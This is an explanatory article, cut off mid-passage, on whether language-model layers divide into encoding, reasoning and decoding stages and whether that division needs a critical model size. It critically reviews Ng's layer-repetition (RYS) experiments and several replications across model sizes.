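# Does reasoning become a separate function only in large language models? What layer-by-layer analyses show about encoding, reasoning and decoding

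## What does it mean for a language model's layers to encode, reason and decode?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and predicts what comes next. Most current ones are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. The layers share one design, but each has its own parameters, which are numbers set during training. A small model may have around thirty layers and a very large one around a hundred. The design gives no layer a particular job, so any division of labour between layers must arise in training, and researchers have to find it by experiment.

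In *LLM Neuroanatomy*, David Noel Ng (2026) suggested that early layers encode the input into an abstract form, middle layers reason on that form, and late layers decode the result back into words. Ng added that the three functions occupy separate layers only in models above a "critical mass of parameters". In smaller models, they would be mixed together across the same layers.

### From a prompt to a prediction

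Before a language model processes the question "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?", software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then looks up each token's embedding, which is a vector, or long list of numbers. At this point, the vector for "webs" encodes little more than which token it is.

The vectors then pass through the layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as an attention part followed by a feed-forward network. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so it can add information from "animal" and "spins" to the vector for "webs". The feed-forward network works on each position separately. It transforms the information there and often adds stored facts, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues,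 2026).

Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes something and adds it on. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the vector *h* at one position after layer *k* is

*h*(*k*) = *h*(*k* − 1) + attention output of layer *k* + feed-forward output of layer *k*

The hidden state *h*(*k*) at a given position is the embedding plus everything that layers 1 to *k* have added there. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. What a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, so layer 30 can directly use what layer 2 added. This is one reason not to expect sharp boundaries between stages.

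After the last layer, the model uses only the hidden state at the final token to predict the next one. This is enough because attention has given that position access to everything before it. The unembedding matrix turns this hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the software samples a token from them. If the model gets the example right, that token is "eight". The software then appends the token to the text and runs all the layers again to produce the next one.

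Most modern language models are called "decoder-only" because they keep only the decoder of the original transformer, which was built for translation and had a separate encoder. The name can be confusing here because Ng's proposal places both an encoding and a decoding stage inside that single stack of layers. These stages involve more than the embedding and unembedding matrices at the two ends of the stack. Elhage and colleagues showed that a transformer with these matrices but no layers can only guess the next token from the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

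### Reasoning within one pass

Suppose a prompt asks how many legs the animal that spins webs has. To answer "eight", the model should represent "spider" at some intermediate step, even though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* argues more generally that if a problem takes several steps in series, the intermediate results must appear in the residual stream, since it is the bottleneck between one layer and the next.

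In this case they do. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens*, a post on a website for inspecting models' internals, describes asking a Qwen model the question. The model answered correctly without writing out any thoughts, and the top word in a readout of its internal state was "spiders". The readout tool comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026). It estimates which words a hidden state at a given layer makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text, on average over a thousand prompts.

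In most research on layers, "reasoning" means this kind of computation within a single pass through the stack, as distinct from the written chain of thought, in which a model spells out intermediate steps as text before giving an answer. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares the two. Each step in a written chain takes a full pass through the model and leaves its result in the text, so the chain can only be as long as the text the model can take in. Inside the stack, a step takes one layer and leaves its result in a hidden state, and the number of layers limits the number of steps. A token carries about 15 bits, while a hidden state of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each carries 40,960.

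The distinction affects how to interpret experiments. A model that can't answer a question in one pass may answer it easily once it can write down "spider" and start again from the first layer. A test that lets a model write out a long solution measures both kinds of reasoning at once. The score reflects hundreds of passes, so a damaged layer has hundreds of chances to cause an error.

### Three claims in one

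The idea of stages is older than Ng's version. Zhu and colleagues review work on "layer specialization", in which shallow layers handle local and grammatical information, intermediate layers do most of the multi-step reasoning, and deep layers finalize the output. Gurnee and colleagues report something similar for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Barez and colleagues find the most informative readouts in layers between roughly 38% and 92% of the model's depth. Readouts are noise before this range and turn into the next token after it.

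Those percentages are relative depths, a layer's position as a share of the total, so they can be used to compare models with different numbers of layers. They fit the three stages well enough. But the tool looks for words the model might produce, so noise in the early layers could mean only that the content there is not in the form of words. Results from one large model also do not establish what small models lack.

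It helps to pull apart three claims that discussions of stages tend to merge.

One meaning is that encoding, reasoning and decoding happen at different depths in the model, so a researcher could identify a range of layers as the reasoning part.

Functions can also be separate in the sense that they use different neurons or attention heads, whichever layers these are in. A single layer has many heads, and each works in a small slice of the residual stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of thousands. Elhage and colleagues note that two heads can easily write to slices that don't overlap, so that they never affect each other. Encoding and reasoning could then share every layer of a model and still be separate. However, single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, which Barez and colleagues call polysemanticity, and such neurons can't be assigned to a single function.

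The last claim is about size: one or the other separation is absent in models below some critical size and appears abruptly above it.

Either of the first two can be true without the third. Models of all sizes might have ordered stages, in which case there is no critical size. Or the overlap between stages might shrink a little with every doubling of the parameter count. Large models would then be more cleanly divided than small ones, as Ng observed, but there would still be no critical size. Suppose a measure of separation runs from 0 to 1. Values of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 for models of 1, 4, 16 and 64 billion parameters would be a gradual trend, while values of 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 would suggest a threshold. Testing only the smallest and largest models gives 0.2 and 0.5 in both cases, so distinguishing them requires several sizes in between, preferably from one family of models with the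 same training.

### What grows when a model grows

A model's size, measured as a parameter count, depends on both its depth and its width, which is the length of the hidden-state vector. IBM gives the shapes of the matrices in an OpenAI model with a width of 12,288. Each layer has four square matrices of 12,288 by 12,288 and two rectangular ones four times as large, for a total of 12 × 12,288², or about 1.8 billion parameters. The model has 576 of these matrices, six per layer, so it has 96 layers and about 174 billion parameters. In this design, doubling the number of layers doubles the parameter count, while doubling the width quadruples it.

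Larger models have both more layers and greater width, but the two grow unevenly. According to jspace, an open replication of the work by Gurnee and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and a width of 3,584, and Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. Qwen2-72B, the model in Ng's main experiment, has 80 layers. It has about ten times the parameters of Qwen2.5-7B but not quite three times the layers, and most of the remaining growth is in width. Extra layers allow more steps in sequence, while extra width allows the model to hold more information in parallel. If reasoning did become separate somewhere between 7 and 72 billion parameters, the cause could be the extra layers, the extra width or the amount of training data, which the parameter count does not reflect.

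The best-understood sharp threshold in transformers involves the number of layers. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. After A B C A B, for example, it helps predict C. Elhage and colleagues found such heads only in models with at least two attention layers. A head in an earlier layer must first copy information about each token to the position after it, and the induction head then uses that information to find the C that followed the first B. Widening a one-layer model therefore would not give it induction heads. Induction heads also appear abruptly during training, as Barez and colleagues recount, even though the model's size never changes, so a sudden change during training is not evidence for a critical number of parameters.

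### Probes, ablation and patching

Three methods supply much of the evidence about what layers do.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a layer's hidden states, for instance whether a word is a noun. If it succeeds, the information is present at that layer, but later layers may never use it, so the evidence is correlational. A powerful enough probe can also compute the property itself, so careful studies train a second probe on random labels and compare the scores.

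Ablation means removing or overwriting a part of the network and measuring what gets worse. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, set all the attention and feed-forward weights of one layer to zero, so that the residual stream passed through unchanged. In models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, removing the most critical layers cut accuracy in mathematics by 60% to 80%, whereas the worst losses on factual questions were 10% to 30%. A drop in accuracy is causal evidence that the model needed the layer, but doesn't by itself show what the layer does. Zeroing a layer near the bottom of the Qwen models left them unable to produce coherent text, which would ruin a score on any test, so only a comparison between tasks can show that a layer matters specifically for reasoning. An unchanged score doesn't prove that a part was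 unused either, since other parts may do the same work.

Patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation from a run on a different input. One could take the hidden state from a question about the animal that makes honey and insert it at some layer into the run on the question about webs. If the answer changes from eight to six, that hidden state carried the identity of the animal in a form that later layers used. Like ablation, patching gives causal evidence, but it is more specific because it tests what a state contains as well as whether the model's answer depends on it.

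### The BERT pipeline

The best-known early result on ordered layers came from probes. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) studied BERT, a Google transformer trained to fill in missing words using the words on both sides. Older language software was a pipeline of separate programs. One labelled the parts of speech, the next parsed the sentence, and later ones identified who did what to whom and which expressions referred to the same thing. Tenney and colleagues tested whether BERT's layers followed the same order.

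They froze the model's weights and trained probes for eight such tasks. For each task, they measured which layers a probe relied on most when it could use all of them, and how much its score improved with each additional layer. On both measures, the tasks followed roughly the order of the old pipeline, with parts of speech first, then sentence structure, then semantic roles, then coreference.

The order held only on average. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first classified "toronto" as a city. They switched to a sports team in later layers, after the word's semantic role had become clear, so a step that usually comes later corrected one that usually comes earlier. The stages were also blurred. Grammatical information was concentrated in a few layers, but for some semantic tasks the probes drew almost evenly on all the layers.

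The comparison between two versions of BERT is relevant to the question of a critical size. One has 12 layers and about 110 million parameters, the other 24 layers and about 340 million, and both learned from the same 3.3 billion words. Each task peaked at roughly the same relative depth in both models, so ordered layers do not require a model with billions of parameters. But Tenney and colleagues warn that a pattern found by a probe does not show how the model uses the information. Also, all eight tasks concern the analysis of a sentence, which in Ng's terms is encoding, and none requires a hidden step like the one from webs to a spider to eight legs.

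## Where does the claim of a critical size come from?

Ng proposed the critical size in March 2026, near the end of the first of two blog posts about improving models by running some of their layers twice. Ng offered it as a possible reason why the method had worked so well on a model with 72 billion parameters when nothing comparable had turned up in smaller models. The claim therefore depends on what the experiments with repeated layers measured.

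### Base64 and Goliath

The idea began with two observations in late 2023. One was Ng's finding that a capable language model could answer questions in Base64, an encoding that turns any data into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. In Base64, "What is the capital of France?" begins V2hhdCBpcyB0aGU. The model would reply with a Base64 string that decoded to the right answer, even when the question took several steps. It had no decoding tool, so it had to read the code, find the answer and encode it using only its layers. This gave Ng the idea of the three stages, with the middle layers working on one abstract form whatever the format of the input.

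Ng thought models had almost certainly never seen conversations in Base64 during training. Posting as dnhkng, Ng announced the work on the forum Hacker News in *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs* (2026), where readers pointed out that scraped web pages and badly decoded emails contain plenty of Base64 text. Ng accepted the point but replied that a model must still convert Base64 into something its ordinary machinery can use, because separate machinery for Base64 seemed implausible. That is a fair argument for some shared representation, but a correct answer in Base64 doesn't show which layers do the converting or whether they do anything else.

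The other observation involved Goliath-120b, a model built by Alpindale, a user of the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Alpindale stitched together slices of two 80-layer models, both fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 2 70B. The slices were 15 or 16 layers long and alternated between the two models. Each slice started seven or eight layers before where the previous one ended. For example, the output from around layer 16 of one model went into layer 8 of the other.

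During training, each layer in the two models had received only the output of the layer just before it, never that of a later one. Goliath's answers were decent but no breakthrough, yet Ng was astonished that it worked at all.

The residual stream helps explain this. Because all the layers share it, layers 8 and 16 work on similar vectors, as one Hacker News reader noted. The two source models also derived from the same model, so a given dimension of the vector probably meant the same thing in both. Goliath is good evidence that a model can still work with some of its layers out of order. The further idea that these reorderable layers do the reasoning came from combining Goliath with Base64. Ng reasoned that if the middle layers all work in one abstract form, a model could run some of them twice and get extra steps of reasoning without any training.

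### Running a block of layers twice

*RYS*, the code Ng released, describes each modified model by a pair of numbers (*i*, *j*), with the layers numbered from 0. The model runs layers 0 to *j* − 1, jumps back, and runs everything from layer *i* to the end. Layers *i* to *j* − 1 therefore run twice. In a model with nine layers, the pair (2, 7) gives this order:

0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, then 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8

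That makes 14 layers, five more than the original nine, with no change to the weights. In general, a model with *N* layers runs *j* of them before the jump and *N* − *i* after it, for a total of *N* + (*j* − *i*).

Ng wanted to try every possible block. Only one block ends after the first layer, two blocks end after the second, three after the third, and so on. For the 80 layers of Qwen2-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the number of blocks is

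1 + 2 + 3 + … + 80 = 80 × 81 / 2 = 3,240

Including the unmodified model, there were 3,241 models to test. Running a full set of benchmarks on each one would have taken years on Ng's hardware, two gaming graphics cards in a basement. Ng needed tests with very short answers that a program could mark. The tests also had to require unrelated abilities, so that a block that helped with both was likely to be doing something general.

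The test Ng chose for mathematics had 16 questions, such as the cube root of 74,088,893,247 (about 4,200). The model had to give the nearest whole number straight away, with no written working. Models often got such answers nearly right and then dropped the last digit, so Ng gave partial credit. The scoring program pads the shorter number with zeros until both have the same length, and then computes

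score = (1 − relative error) × (1 − number of padded digits / total digits)

Suppose the right answer is 4302459 and the model gives 430245. The padded answer, 4302450, is almost exactly right, but it scores about 0.86 because one of the seven digits was missing. A model that gives 123356789 instead of 123456789 has a wrong digit in the middle and still scores 0.9992. The test is far more sensitive to missing digits than to most calculation errors, so a block could raise the score just by making the model finish its numbers.

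For the other test, Ng used 16 scenarios from EQ-Bench, a benchmark of emotional understanding. The model reads about a social situation and rates from 0 to 100 how strongly a character feels particular emotions.

Each modified model took a few minutes to test, and the whole sweep took days. Ng plotted the results as heatmaps. Each point represents one block, and its colour shows whether repeating that block raised or lowered the score.

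The mathematics map roughly fit the three-stage pattern. Repeating only the first few layers made the model worse, and so did repeating almost any of the last 20. Repeating nearly any block that ended before about layer 60 helped, wherever the block started. The EQ map instead had small patches of improvement between regions where scores fell, with the clearest patch near (45, 55). Repeating any of the last ten layers had almost no effect on the EQ score.

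If the last layers turn the model's internal representations back into words, repeating those layers should disrupt both the emotion ratings and the multiplication answers. Perhaps it didn't because an emotion rating has at most three digits, while one of the multiplication answers has 28. Slight damage to the writing stage could make the long number wrong without changing the rating. That would fit Ng's proposal, but it would also mean that the mathematics test measured writing as well as reasoning.

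### The leaderboard result

The best block for the two tests combined was (45, 52). The model runs layers 0 to 51 and then layers 45 to 79, so seven layers just past the middle run twice. If the repeated layers count as separate copies, the model grows from 72 to 78 billion parameters. Ng called the method RYS, for "Repeat Your Self".

Ng then applied the same block to a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-72B by another Hugging Face user, MaziyarPanahi, and submitted the result, RYS-XLarge, to Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, where it took first place. The gains Ng reports, such as +17.72% on one benchmark, are relative changes, not percentage points, as the unmodified model's scores in MaziyarPanahi's *calme-2.1-qwen2-72b* show.

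| Benchmark | Unmodified | RYS-XLarge | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.63 | 79.96 | −1.67 | −2.05% |
| BBH (varied hard tasks) | 57.33 | 58.77 | +1.44 | +2.51% |
| MATH Lvl 5 (hardest mathematics problems) | 36.03 | 38.97 | +2.94 | +8.16% |
| GPQA (doctoral-level science) | 17.45 | 17.90 | +0.45 | +2.58% |
| MuSR (long word problems) | 20.15 | 23.72 | +3.57 | +17.72% |
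| MMLU-PRO (broad knowledge) | 49.05 | 49.20 | +0.15 | +0.31% |
| Average | 43.61 | 44.75 | +1.14 | +2.61% |

The average rose by just over one point. MuSR has the most striking percentage partly because its starting score was so low.

Scores rose most on MuSR and MATH, which both require several steps of reasoning. MuSR tests whether models can solve murder mysteries and keep track of objects in a story, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI. Scores hardly changed on MMLU-PRO, which relies more on knowledge, and fell on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions such as avoiding capital letters. One would expect this pattern if the repeated layers did reasoning, although one submission is little evidence.

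Ng had not used the six benchmarks to choose the block, so the leaderboard was an independent test of it. Such a test was needed because the best of 3,240 candidates on a 16-question test will have scored well partly by luck. Models derived from RYS-XLarge held the top four places in early 2026, but other people had fine-tuned them further, so their scores are weaker evidence that the repetition itself helps.

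### From blocks to circuits

Before trying blocks, Ng tried the simpler approach of running one middle layer several times in a row. This almost always made the model worse, and the few improvements were small enough to be noise. On Hacker News, Ng made the stronger claim that "single-layer duplication does nothing".

Ng inferred that the seven layers work like steps in a recipe, because only repeating whole blocks helped. If each middle layer simply refined the result of the one before, repeating any one of them should also help a little. On Ng's account, repeating a single step is useless, but repeating the whole sequence gives the model a second attempt at the problem. Ng calls such a group of layers a circuit and describes it as indivisible.

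Some support came from GLM-4.7, a newer model from the Chinese company Z.ai. For blocks starting at layer 35, the mathematics score didn't improve until the block reached about layer 43. It then rose clearly, but the gain vanished once the block extended past about layer 46. Ng interpreted these two points as the boundaries of a circuit.

Other results fit the idea less well. In Qwen2-72B itself, the mathematics map had no such sharp edges, since almost any block before layer 60 helped. The block in GLM-4.7 improved mathematics but had no matching patch on the EQ map, so it could well be a circuit for arithmetic and is not evidence of a general reasoning stage.

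A Hacker News reader, hashmap, tried the method on an 80-layer model with a different set of questions, some of them written by an AI model. Ng's configuration raised the overall score only from 0.539 to 0.545, while repeating layers 48 to 53 two extra times raised it to 0.774. Hashmap also reported that running those layers in reverse order made little difference, which is odd if they carry out steps that depend on order. Because the questions were improvised, this is only anecdotal evidence, but reversing the layers is a good test of the circuit idea and worth repeating properly.

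### What Ng found in smaller models

The claim of a critical size appears in a single paragraph of the first post. Ng writes that smaller models "seem to be more complex", with encoding, reasoning and decoding "more entangled, spread across the entire stack", and that these become more separate as models get larger. Ng suggests that large models have more room to develop general circuits for thinking, and that this "may be why" the method worked so well at 72 billion parameters. Below the critical mass, Ng writes, the "reasoning cortex" "hasn't fully differentiated from the rest of the brain".

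The only evidence in that paragraph is one sentence, "I never found a single area of duplication that generalised across tasks". Ng adds that it was possible to improve one ability at the expense of another. Elsewhere in the post, Ng mentions having tested several Llama models and the smaller Qwen2 models before moving on to Qwen2-72B. The post gives no scores for those earlier tests, nor even a rough parameter count for the critical mass. Ng also left the historical runs out of the published code, so nobody can use it to recheck the original results.

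Ng has published two of the smaller models. *RYS-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct*, a version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with repeated layers, averaged 26.44 on the leaderboard, and *RYS-Phi-3-medium-4k-instruct* averaged 28.38. Repeating layers made the Phi-3 model about a quarter larger than Microsoft's original, with 17.7 billion parameters instead of 14 billion, whereas it made Qwen2-72B 8% larger. Ng's pages for the two models list only the scores with repeated layers, so they don't show whether repetition helped.

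Even if the search in small models was thorough, finding no block that helped on both tests is not enough to show that encoding, reasoning and decoding are entangled. Both tests involve all three, since the model has to read a question, work something out and write a number. Comparing the tests can show whether the same layers serve arithmetic and social judgement, but not whether reasoning has its own layers. For example, a small model could read with its first ten layers, do arithmetic in the next five, judge emotions in the five after that, and write with the rest. Its stages would be separate, yet a search for one short block that improved both scores might well fail, and repeating the arithmetic layers could easily disrupt the emotional ratings.

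Even in a model with separate stages, repetition works only if the block can accept its own output as input and a second run improves the result. A small model could have a distinct reasoning stage whose output is too different from its input for a second run to help. Ng recognises the problem at the point where the model jumps back, and suspects that a little fine-tuning of the layers on either side would fix it. None of the small-model searches Ng describes included such fine-tuning.

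### Qwen3.5-27B and the repeated layer 33

The follow-up post, *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, used a smaller and more recent model from the same family, Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers. Ng chose it partly because of the claim about size. Ng wrote that if repetition still worked with 27 billion parameters, the circuits would be robust in a more compact model, and that failure would be interesting too. Neither result could have contradicted the first post, because that post hadn't specified the critical size.

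Repeating a block of layers did improve the model's scores. The best single block on the two 16-question tests was (24, 35), which contains eleven layers. Repeating it raised the mathematics score from 0.8763 to 0.9966, out of a maximum of 1, and the EQ score from 0.7394 to 0.8294.

Ng also searched much more widely than before. In one search, Ng combined several blocks and tested 3,024 arrangements. In another, Ng used a small statistical model to rank two million candidates and tested the top 100. In a third, Ng repeated one layer at a time, running it between two and eight times, which made 448 versions. Running layer 10 three times improved the mathematics score by 0.0774 but barely changed the EQ score.

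Ng acknowledges that sixteen questions are too few for a final ranking, and therefore retested 397 of the best candidates from all the searches on 120 mathematics questions and 139 EQ scenarios. Only four did better than every smaller modification. All four come from the same region, and each is either a single layer or a block of neighbouring layers.

| Layers run twice | Extra layers | Mathematics | EQ | Sum |
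|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1 | +0.0179 | +0.0945 | +0.1124 |
| 31–33 | 3 | +0.0207 | +0.0972 | +0.1179 |
| 30–34 | 5 | +0.0279 | +0.0979 | +0.1257 |
| 26–33 | 8 | +0.0279 | +0.1009 | +0.1288 |

The gains in mathematics are much smaller here than on the 16 questions. The earlier best block, (24, 35), is missing from the table. It has more layers than any block listed, so it can't have scored above 0.1288, well below its original 0.2104.

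Surprisingly, running layer 33 a second time (first row) gives 0.1124, or 87% of the best total of 0.1288. The share is 94% for the EQ score alone and 64% for mathematics. The seven other layers in the largest block together add very little.

Ng considers this exactly what the circuit hypothesis predicts: a small core around layers 30 to 34 performs a complete operation, and the layers around it help slightly. But in the first post, Ng had argued for circuits because repeating one layer does not help. If layers 30 to 34 were indivisible, repeating layer 33 alone should not have helped either. Ng comes close to conceding this in a note under the table, admitting that the repeat of layer 33 is a single-layer repeat as well as a block and joking that calling it a block "makes the story nicer".

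Layer 33 may make an adjustment that is useful in both tests, and making it twice may be better than making it once. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the whole circuit fits into one layer in this model. If "circuit" could mean any single layer that helps when it runs twice, the hypothesis would no longer predict anything about blocks. In the mathematics column, going from one repeated layer to five raises the gain by more than half, which could support Ng's view, but the difference is only 0.01 on a test of 120 questions.

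The result for layer 33 also casts doubt on the small tests. In the search through single layers, which used 16 scenarios, no repeat raised the EQ score by more than 0.0131, and layer 33 was among the layers tested. On the 139 scenarios, repeating layer 33 raised the score by 0.0945, at least seven times as much. Unless the two runs differed in some way that Ng doesn't mention, the 16 scenarios badly understated the effect. If the tests on the earlier models were equally small, Ng could have missed useful single layers in Qwen2-72B, and blocks that helped with both tasks in the smaller models.

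Ng's two posts also differ on which models have circuits. In the first, Ng says that only large models have well-separated functions. At the end of the second, Ng calls circuits a general property of transformers and lists Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen2-72B, Llama-3-70B and Phi-3 as models that have them. The Phi-3 model that Ng had uploaded has 14 billion parameters before any repetition. If its circuits are the same kind as those in Qwen2-72B, the critical size must be below 14 billion.

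## What does repeating layers show in models of other sizes?

Ng's code and test questions are public, so anyone with a good graphics card can repeat the experiment on a smaller model. Several hobbyists have done so, and academic researchers had already begun running layers twice for other reasons. Together they have tested models from 70 million to 32 billion parameters. If Ng is right about a critical size, repeating a block of layers in a small model should improve one task only by making another worse, and only larger models should have blocks that improve every task when repeated.

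### Hobbyist sweeps of Qwen3 models

*One Layer, +12%*, a post on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things, reports the closest copy of Ng's experiment. The blogger, a hobbyist, tried repeating every block of consecutive layers in Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters and 36 layers, and ran Ng's two 16-question tests on all 667 configurations, including the unmodified model.

The heatmaps showed the same three zones as Ng's. Repeating a wide block that began before layer 5 made the model produce garbage, and the blogger reports the same for layers from about 30 onwards. The gains came from repeating layers in between, mostly layers 5 to 27. EQ scores rose most with blocks around layers 7 to 15 and mathematics scores with blocks around layers 21 to 27, while blocks between layers 15 and 20 improved both. Ng's only stated evidence for a critical size was never having found such a shared area in a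 small model, but this model has one with only 4 billion parameters.

Some results don't fit neatly into the zones. The highest combined score, 14.0% above the unmodified model's, came from repeating layers 14 to 35. Layer 35 is the last layer, so this repeat sent a hidden state that was ready to be turned into a word back into layer 14. Repeating layer 2 alone, inside the supposed encoding zone, raised the score by 3.4%. With 666 candidates and 32 questions, both gains could be due to chance, as could many others on the map.

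The blogger was most surprised by the results of repeating single layers. Running one layer twice improved on the unmodified model's score for 14 of the 35 layers tested, and repeating layer 21 alone raised the combined score by 11.9%. The count of 14 isn't impressive in itself, since about half the layers would improve the score if repetition changed it at random. Seven of the eight best layers lie between 17 and 26, which is more telling because chance would have scattered them over the whole stack.

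The blogger thinks layers in small models are less specialised, so any one of them can do some general reasoning, whereas Ng's 27-billion-parameter model needs a whole block. The results don't support this contrast, because the best single layer achieved a similar share of the best gain in both models, about 85% in the 4-billion model and 87% in Ng's larger retest of the 27-billion model. The blogger lists the gain from Ng's layer 33 as only 1.5%, but in Ng's table that figure is the increase in the model's size.

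Another hobbyist project, *RYS on small language models*, tests four sizes of Qwen3 on mathematics, EQ and multi-step reasoning. These are the blocks it selected, in Ng's notation, where (10, 13) means layers 10 to 12 run twice.

| Model | Block | Blocks tried | Mathematics | EQ | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | (10, 13) | — | +6.3% | about 0 | about 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | (7, 10) | 51 | +9.1% | +0.94 | −6% |
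| Qwen3-8B | (16, 19) | 117 | +6.7% | −1.17 | +23.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | (20, 28) | 63 | +4.5% | +0.04 | +18% |

Only the block in the largest model improves all three scores, and its EQ gain is just 0.04. The EQ score changed by about 1 in the models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, so a slightly different set of scenarios could have turned the gain into a loss. The result is therefore weak evidence for Ng's proposal, which predicts this pattern if the critical size is between 8 and 32 billion parameters.

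It was also the only one of the 63 blocks tried in that model that improved all three scores. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, one block in eight, or about eight of the 63, would improve all three. A single success is therefore weak evidence that the large model has a general reasoning block. The reasoning scores also seem to come from only a few questions. Changes of 6%, 18% and 23.5% match one, three and four questions out of 17, so the apparently large gain at 32 billion parameters may come from three questions.

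### A larger test with the opposite result

*CircuitProbe* (Panuganti, 2026) used 250 questions, 100 on school mathematics and the rest on logic, dates and causes. Repeating a block changed the scores as follows.

| Model | Parameters | Unmodified | With repeated block | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 40.0% | 42.4% | +2.4 |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 16.4% | 26.4% | +10.0 |
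| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 60.0% | 60.4% | +0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 billion | 49.2% | 54.0% | +4.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 7.2 billion | 52.8% | 47.2% | −5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 billion | 50.4% | 48.8% | −1.6 |

Panuganti concludes that repetition helps models of up to 3 billion parameters and harms those of 7 billion or more. That would be the reverse of Ng's pattern. However, most of these differences are too small to support any conclusion about size. The standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is

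√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

A score of 50% on 250 questions has a standard error of √(0.25 / 250) = 0.032, or about 3 points. The difference between two such scores, if they are independent, has a standard error of about 4.5 points. Both versions of each model answered the same questions, which should make the comparison somewhat more precise, but the paper doesn't report how many individual answers changed. Only TinyLlama's gain of 10 points is clearly larger than random variation.

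The unmodified models' scores are also odd. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about ten points higher than the larger models in its family, which is too large a gap to attribute to chance. Panuganti's program checked whether the expected answer appeared anywhere in the generated text, so the scores may partly reflect how the models format their answers or how much they write. Repeating layers could affect formatting and length as easily as it affects reasoning.

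The Mistral model that lost 5.6 points here had gained 41.2 points on a smaller reasoning test, going from 5 to 12 right answers out of 17 (29.4% to 70.6%). Panuganti suggests that repetition strengthened particular reasoning skills while disrupting broader ones, such as following instructions. Even if that is right, the effect of repetition on a 7-billion-parameter model depends on the test, so comparing sizes on one test can't settle whether small models lack separate functions.

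### Gains outside the middle

The locations of Panuganti's blocks also don't fit Ng's account. CircuitProbe is a method for finding promising blocks without trying them all. It runs a few example texts through a model and measures how much each layer changes the hidden state. One score is based on where these changes stabilize after the first layers, and the other on which layers make unusually large changes. In nine models, the first score picked blocks at 9–25% of depth and the second picked blocks at 86–100%. Panuganti calls both kinds "reasoning circuits", although Ng places encoding and decoding at those depths.

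Some block always ranks highest on each score, so the regularity is weaker evidence than it seems. Only repeating the layers can show whether a block is useful, and Panuganti had such results for three of the nine models. In Qwen2.5-7B the best of ten blocks was layers 3 to 5, and in Mistral the best of twelve was layers 2 to 4. These sweeps were coarse, with starting positions five layers apart. The paper's list of predictions gives layers 6 to 10 for Qwen2.5-7B, not layers 3 to 5.

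Still, independent evidence supports gains from repeating layers near the start. In *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025) repeated one self-attention layer at a time in four Pythia models, which share a design and range from 70 million to 1 billion parameters. They tested ten tasks, including logical deduction and picking the odd word out of a list. Running a layer from the first tenth of the stack one extra time raised scores by an average of 8.8% relative to the original score. Repeating middle layers had mixed effects, and repeating late layers tended to lower scores.

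Eyal and colleagues found that the gains depended more on the task than on model size. In brief checks on larger models, repeating the first layer improved the average by 8.4% in Pythia 6.9B and by 6.8% in Llama 3.1 8B. So there is no sign of a threshold between 70 million and 8 billion parameters, or that the useful layers move to the middle as models grow. Some of the tests were very small, though, with 39 questions in one task and 50 in another.

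These results don't flatly contradict the hobbyist heatmaps, where repeating wide blocks of layers near the start hurt performance but repeating layer 2 or layer 5 alone helped. They do make it hard to argue that the layers worth repeating are a reasoning stage. Eyal and colleagues looked at why repeating the first layer of Pythia 160M raised its score on the odd-one-out task from 0.25 to 0.34. In examples that the model now got right, the words that belonged together paid less attention to the word that didn't, so the extra pass had changed how the model read the list. A clearer reading of the question helps with almost any reasoning task, so a higher score on such a task does not show that the repeated layer does the reasoning.

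### Repetition with smaller steps

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, offer a different account of what happens when layers repeat. It starts from the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. For a single layer or a whole block, let *F*(*x*) be everything it adds to a hidden state *x*, and *g*(*x*) the result:

*g*(*x*) = *x* + *F*(*x*)

This has the same form as Euler's method, a simple way to follow a quantity that changes continuously. If *F*(*x*) is the speed at which *x* is moving, and that speed stays constant for one unit of time, *x* ends up at *x* + *F*(*x*). On this view, one pass through the block is one Euler step.

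A toy example with a single number shows what goes wrong when the block runs twice. Suppose a block always moves *x* halfway towards 8, by adding *F*(*x*) = (8 − *x*)/2. Starting from 0, one pass gives 4, and a second pass gives 6. But the later layers only received 4 in training, so they learned to work with that value, and 6 overshoots it.

Chen and colleagues therefore make each pass count for less. With *K* passes, they update the hidden state after each one by the rule

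*x* ← (1 − 1/*K*) *x* + (1/*K*) *g*(*x*)

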